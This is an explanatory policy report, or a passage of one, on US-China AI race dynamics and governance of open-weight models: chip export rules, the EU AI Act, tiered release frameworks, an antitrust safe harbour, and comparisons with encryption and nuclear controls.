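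In the assurance game, each government's better choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is worth 2 + 6q on average and going ahead is worth 4 + 2q, so holding back is better when *q* is above 50%. The same two governments, with the same interests, could therefore settle into either restraint or a race, depending on whether each thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back. Inspections or reliable information could be enough to sustain restraint, even without a penalty for going ahead.

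The United States and China probably face different incentives for different models. A Chinese company that trails its American competitors gains from publishing a good programming assistant whether or not they publish theirs, so assurances that they won't publish wouldn't be enough to stop it. A model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon threatens both countries, and each government might prefer to keep it private if the other did the same.

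In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, the AI researcher Grace (2026) doubts that rushing clearly serves even the selfish interests of the side doing it. If an unsafe AI would badly harm the country that built it, that country might do best to hold back even if its rival went ahead. Both payoffs for going ahead in the table would then be lower than the players think, and changing their understanding of the danger would help most.

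### Is there a race at all?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. Most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the country's leaders mainly wanted to spread AI through the economy and had not made AGI a national goal. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state project on the scale of the one that built the first atomic bomb, and concluded that the race to AGI was between American companies.

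Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors on a later paper, adds evidence from 2026. China's AI+ plan doesn't mention AGI, and the five-year plan released in March says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards it. Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's compute, which a large state project to build AGI would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

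American companies have profited from the idea of a race. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its suggestions for President Trump's AI plan. Opponents of a 2024 California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead.

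In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh says that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction and in important respects still is one. He calls it a dangerous fiction because it could come true. If American officials believe that China is racing, they will speed up and relax safety rules. Chinese officials will see this and may decide that they have to race too. He and Stephen Cave had warned in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely.

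In an assurance game, each warning about the rival lowers the estimated chance that it will hold back, and once that estimate falls low enough, both sides go ahead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described a small example to Transformer. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI plan's opening line about a race had made it much harder to argue for safety rules in China.

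Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the wider problem as a security dilemma, in which the steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. They think AI makes this worse because AI capability is harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge the other's strength. They warn that a race could leave the United States behind, provoke a war, or end with humanity losing control of AI. In October 2026 they still thought China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and urged the United States not to provoke it.

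Others think the race is real and that it would be reckless to act as if it were not. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner as the clearest advocate of this view. He argues that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and that China is still in contention. The historian Niall Ferguson sees two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. In June, Ferguson (2026) found little sign of an arms control agreement between the superpowers.

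Some evidence from China also suggests that it is racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that in April 2025 President Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, that AI was a "strategic technology" and called on officials to master advanced chips. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Intentions can also change faster than a rival can respond, so a cautious American official might prepare for a race without being sure that China had entered one.

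The two sides are partly talking about different things. Chinese and American companies compete, and Kimi K3 shows how close that competition has become. But Xi may have called AI strategic because he wants better factories and independence from American chips, and he warned of its "unprecedented risks" in the same speech. The evidence that Beijing is directing an all-out effort to reach superintelligence first is much weaker. That could change, possibly in response to American policy.

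If China does join such a race, open release becomes less likely. A government that expected the winner to gain lasting military superiority would have little reason to let its companies give their best models to the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who don't think China is racing, expected it to keep supporting open models because they bring goodwill and outside contributions. Rivalry can therefore encourage open release while the stakes are mainly commercial, but discourage it once governments think the winner will dominate.

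## Which choices could still limit or shape open release?

Governments that come to see AI as a contest for dominance may want more control over which weights become public. They can limit the chips that developers need for training, or set conditions on publication. Once the weights are public, governments have to act through the companies that distribute and host the model, or through its users.

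### Chips before training

A large training run needs thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by Nvidia, so the United States can influence Chinese models before they are trained. It has restricted sales of these chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting chips abroad, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the American rule of November 2026 targets these rentals. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, will decide who gets a licence, although BIS (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

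A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already rent more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule covers computing used to train models for Chinese companies, so a developer can't avoid it by paying a foreign firm to do the training.

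That limit is low enough to rule out frontier training. At 40% of their top speed, a reasonable assumption, 760 H100s would do about 10^25 calculations in a year. The largest Chinese model released by October used about twice as many, so training it would have taken about two years. But 760 chips are plenty for fine-tuning, and sixteen are enough to run Kimi K3. The rule can therefore slow down the next Chinese model without preventing people from using or fine-tuning those already released.

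ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's AI compute, and a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, thought the overall share could reach a quarter by the end of 2026. In ChinaTalk's model, each tenth of rented compute that the rule stops would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so stopping half would gain the United States five to six months. Chinese models' capabilities would probably be delayed less, because developers can also distill American models.

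Chinese companies expect the rule to hurt them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

It is less clear that the rule will reduce open releases. Chinese start-ups publish their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve everyone who wants their models. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that Moonshot suspended new subscriptions shortly after launching K3, and that DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November to free chips for training. If the shortage gets worse, both companies will have more reason to let others host their models, so the rule could make Chinese open models weaker without reducing how many are released.

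Companies can also evade export rules. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips and may have diverted some to China. According to Hindustan Times, Chinese companies are already looking for ways to rent data centres in America and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States. The rule also exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, and BIS will decide how broadly to interpret the exemption.

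The rule may not survive a legal challenge either. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing power was not an export, and that Congress never passed the bill meant to give BIS authority over it.

Industry insiders told the newspaper, however, that the smuggled chips inside China fall far short of what developers need for training. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chips this year, which is also well below demand. The bigger long-term threat to American influence is that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips. If that works, other Chinese developers could follow as Huawei's production grows.

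### Europe's exemption and where it ends

The European Union has the most developed law on publishing models. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Developers are exempt from this if their model has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and instructions for use are public. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

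The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then evaluate the model, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public.

Kimi K3 is almost certainly above that limit. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would reach 10^25 calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. K3 would probably not qualify for the exemption even if it were below the limit, because the European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that make some commercial users negotiate separately.

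Critics often say that such rules favour established companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. This objection is weak below the limit, where the exemption helps small developers. Developers above the limit have already spent heavily, since training with 10^25 calculations on H100s would cost about 21 million dollars at 3 dollars per chip-hour. If testing cost a hypothetical 2 million dollars, it would add about a tenth to that, which a start-up would notice but could probably afford.

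Enforcement is harder. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the European market. A fine might worry Moonshot if it wants European customers, but a withdrawal order wouldn't delete the copies of K3 that people have already downloaded. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the EU's rules treat a company that significantly changes a model's abilities or risks as the provider of the new version. This clarifies who is responsible when a bank retrains K3, but someone who removes the model's refusals in order to commit crimes is unlikely to register as a provider.

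### Release in tiers

The EU's limit depends on how much computing went into a model, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes basing release decisions on evidence of safety instead. It argues that a choice between "open" and "closed" leaves out useful options in the middle.

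Under one proposal, government AI safety institutes would work with specialists in fields such as biology to define specific threats, agree on tests and set thresholds. A developer would have to show that its model stayed below those thresholds before publishing the weights. Most models would pass and could remain fully open. If a model exceeded a threshold but was scientifically valuable, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Other people could use the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment for running experiments without getting a copy of the weights.

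The paper's main example illustrates its case for shared thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make biological or chemical weapons. An update to DeepSeek's R1, whose weights are public, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the updated R1 may not have been as dangerous, but no common test existed to settle the question.

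*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that public bodies, not developers, assign models to tiers. Models for learning would have open weights and deliberately limited abilities. Research models would require registration and identity checks, which would be stricter for more capable models. Nobody could download frontier models, and only approved organisations could use them. An assessor would look at a model's capability, how independently it can act, the field it is meant for, and its declared purpose and safety record. The model would go into the highest tier that any of these indicated, so a developer couldn't get a powerful hacking model into the bottom tier by calling it educational.

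Sandboxes and hosted access let people use a model without receiving its weights, but approved downloads depend on every recipient following the rules, as the LLaMA leak showed. If a developer approved 1,000 people and each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63%. With 50 people, it would be about 5%. Approved downloads could therefore suit a small group of auditors, but they offer much less protection if thousands of universities receive copies.

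Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them. The people who choose the thresholds and approve the researchers would then have considerable power over how others use AI.

### A risk assessment for the whole life of a model

Concordia AI and Zhipu's framework gives developers a more detailed procedure with six stages: identifying risks, setting thresholds, analysing the model, deciding on a release, reducing the risks and assigning responsibility for them.

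To set a threshold, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what they could make it do with further training. It weighs these risks against society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable next year, if hospitals and power companies fix the flaws it could exploit.

In the analysis, the developer first attacks its own model by fine-tuning it for dangerous tasks, because tests of the original version show only part of what an attacker could get from it. The developer then estimates the marginal risk of release. A model that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only simpler checks. The developer should repeat the relevant tests after any material change, such as new training data or better use of tools.

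The results place the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Remaining risk | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after hostile changes to the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with further precautions | Release in stages or to approved users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend release and reassess |

Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of a staged release. Selected security partners tested the model first. Zhipu then offered wider access through its service and published the weights last.

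The comparison with closed models can understate a model's risk. A model that matches the best closed model at hacking in April might be well behind by December and so qualify for lighter checks, even though it could still do as much damage to an unprotected hospital. The framework partly deals with this by also setting fixed "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and telling developers to review how small increases in risk add up over successive releases.

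A mistake in the assessment would still come to light only after the model's release. Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 after the weights were public. If those tests had convinced Zhipu that the model belonged in the red zone, the company could have warned software makers and asked hosts to stop offering it, but it couldn't have withdrawn copies people had already downloaded. The framework is also voluntary, so other developers can ignore it. A similar assessment would have more effect if Beijing made it a condition of its proposed export licences.

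### Antitrust protection in return for open models

The Manhattan Institute instead wants American companies to publish more models on a predictable schedule. Leading AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, the law against rivals working together to limit competition. They want to cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models, without risking a lawsuit for collusion. The Institute proposes giving this protection only to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models regularly, each after an independent risk evaluation.

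This deal would change the incentives for companies with the best models to keep them private. In the earlier invented example, the leader lost 3 by publishing its weights when the follower published too. Legal protection worth more than 3 would make publishing worthwhile, so Congress wouldn't have to force anyone to publish.

To compete with Chinese models, the releases would need permissive licences as well as good scores. The Institute reports that among models with more than 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese releases use one of two standard permissive licences, compared with 29% of American releases. It accepts that a suitable model would have to beat its Chinese rivals, be safe to publish, and not expose the company's intellectual property. It thinks such models exist, but only in a narrow range. That range may be very narrow, because the best Chinese model is so close behind the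 closed ones.

The safe harbour could mainly benefit the companies that already dominate. A start-up with no valuable closed model to protect would gain little from it, while the largest companies could share information about suspicious customers and perhaps agree on whom to cut off. Congress could limit this coordination by allowing them to discuss attacks and theft but not prices or ordinary customers. It would also have to decide what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If the company could keep its protection without publishing anything, the companies with the most dangerous models would give the public the least in return. Congress could avoid this by requiring them to publish a weaker model instead.

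### After the weights are out

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* relies mainly on download sites and hosting companies to control models whose weights are already public. A site such as Hugging Face can remove a version whose owner advertises that it has no safeguards, and it can require people to identify themselves before downloading a powerful model. Hosting companies can check their customers too. They could supervise most use of a model the size of K3, because few people own enough hardware to run one.

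They would have much less influence over determined criminals. A rule on one site doesn't affect copies on another, and according to the framework, restrictions on an original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. A criminal who already has K3's weights could rent the hardware and run the model without a host that offers it. At 3 dollars per accelerator per hour, the sixteen accelerators needed would cost about 2,300 dollars for a weekend. Sixteen is also far below the number at which the November chip rule applies.

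Large buyers can influence future releases more than existing ones. If American companies stopped using Chinese models, whether by choice or because of a ban, Moonshot would lose some of the fame and host fees that make publishing worthwhile. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there are worried about a ban, according to Business Standard. Federal agencies could add to the pressure through their purchasing rules. But a boycott would remove some of the competition that keeps American prices down, and Moonshot would still have customers elsewhere.

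### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither country can control the other's developers, so some limits would work only if both governments adopted them. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical passages from the two governments' announcements, and neither passage mentions limits on building or publishing models.

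Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave more detail on the plans in November. He said the countries would warn each other promptly about serious incidents and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Within a week, the United States issued its chip rule, and China's Commerce Ministry called it an abuse of export controls. The two governments may be able to compete over chips while cooperating on tests, but each new restriction makes it harder for officials on either side to argue for trusting the other.

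A channel for the United States and China to report AI incidents to each other would be useful even without a wider agreement. If American investigators found that criminals were using a Chinese open model to attack hospitals, they could tell Beijing which security flaws the criminals were exploiting, so that Chinese hospitals could fix them too. Shared tests could help more, because each government might believe a warning about a dangerous model more readily if its own experts had helped design the test.

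Both countries have a strong interest in keeping biological weapons knowledge out of open models, since a pandemic would spread to both. Their interests in cyber capability conflict more. Each government hacks the other and wants powerful tools for its own agencies, but neither benefits when criminals can download those tools. They might therefore agree to limit what companies publish without accepting any limits on their own military development.

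An agreement about publication would also be fairly easy to check, since anyone can see when a company publishes its weights. Checking what a government does in secret is much harder. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a large weapons programme. Anonymous leaks would be the weak point of a publication agreement, because neither side could easily prove that the other's government was responsible.

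In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Dario Amodei called for broader restraint. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Industry coordination could run into the same antitrust problem that the Manhattan Institute wants to solve. Open models could also catch up with closed ones if only the closed developers slowed down.

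### Encryption and nuclear weapons

People who think controls on open models are hopeless often point to encryption. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Companies could usually sell only weak versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one of these keys in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

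Strong encryption software spread despite American export controls. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free email encryption program, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters also printed the program's source code in books, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries. The controls were causing American companies to lose sales to foreign rivals without stopping the spread of encryption, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of them.

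The controls also did lasting harm. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the weak keys that American companies had built for export in the 1990s.

The same could happen to a rule that stopped only American companies from publishing models, since Chinese developers would supply the market instead. But training a frontier model takes far more resources than writing an encryption program, which a good programmer could do from published mathematics. Encryption also mainly protects its users. Police and intelligence agencies lost some access when it spread, but nobody could use it to make a virus.

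Nuclear weapons are the usual counterexample. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine countries have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty helped by offering countries access to civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to build the bomb, although India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and North Korea left.

Governments can enforce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because inspectors can measure the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb needs. The inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a weapon. Libya bought uranium enrichment equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and also obtained a bomb design, but it had not produced the material for a weapon when it gave up its programme in 2003.

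| | Strong encryption | Nuclear weapons | Frontier open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Needed to make the first one | Published mathematics and a programmer | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Thousands of advanced chips, data and skilled staff |
| Needed to make another | A copy of the file | More of the same material | A copy of the file |
| What inspectors can count | Very little | Nuclear material and plants | Chips and data centres used for training |

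Governments can therefore restrict AI through chips, as they restrict nuclear weapons through uranium, but only until a developer publishes the model. The limit on chips would also have to change over time, because better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given AI ability, whereas a bomb will always need several kilograms of fissile material. A fixed limit would let more and more developers train a dangerous model without exceeding it, but if governments kept lowering the limit, they would eventually need to inspect universities and ordinary businesses.
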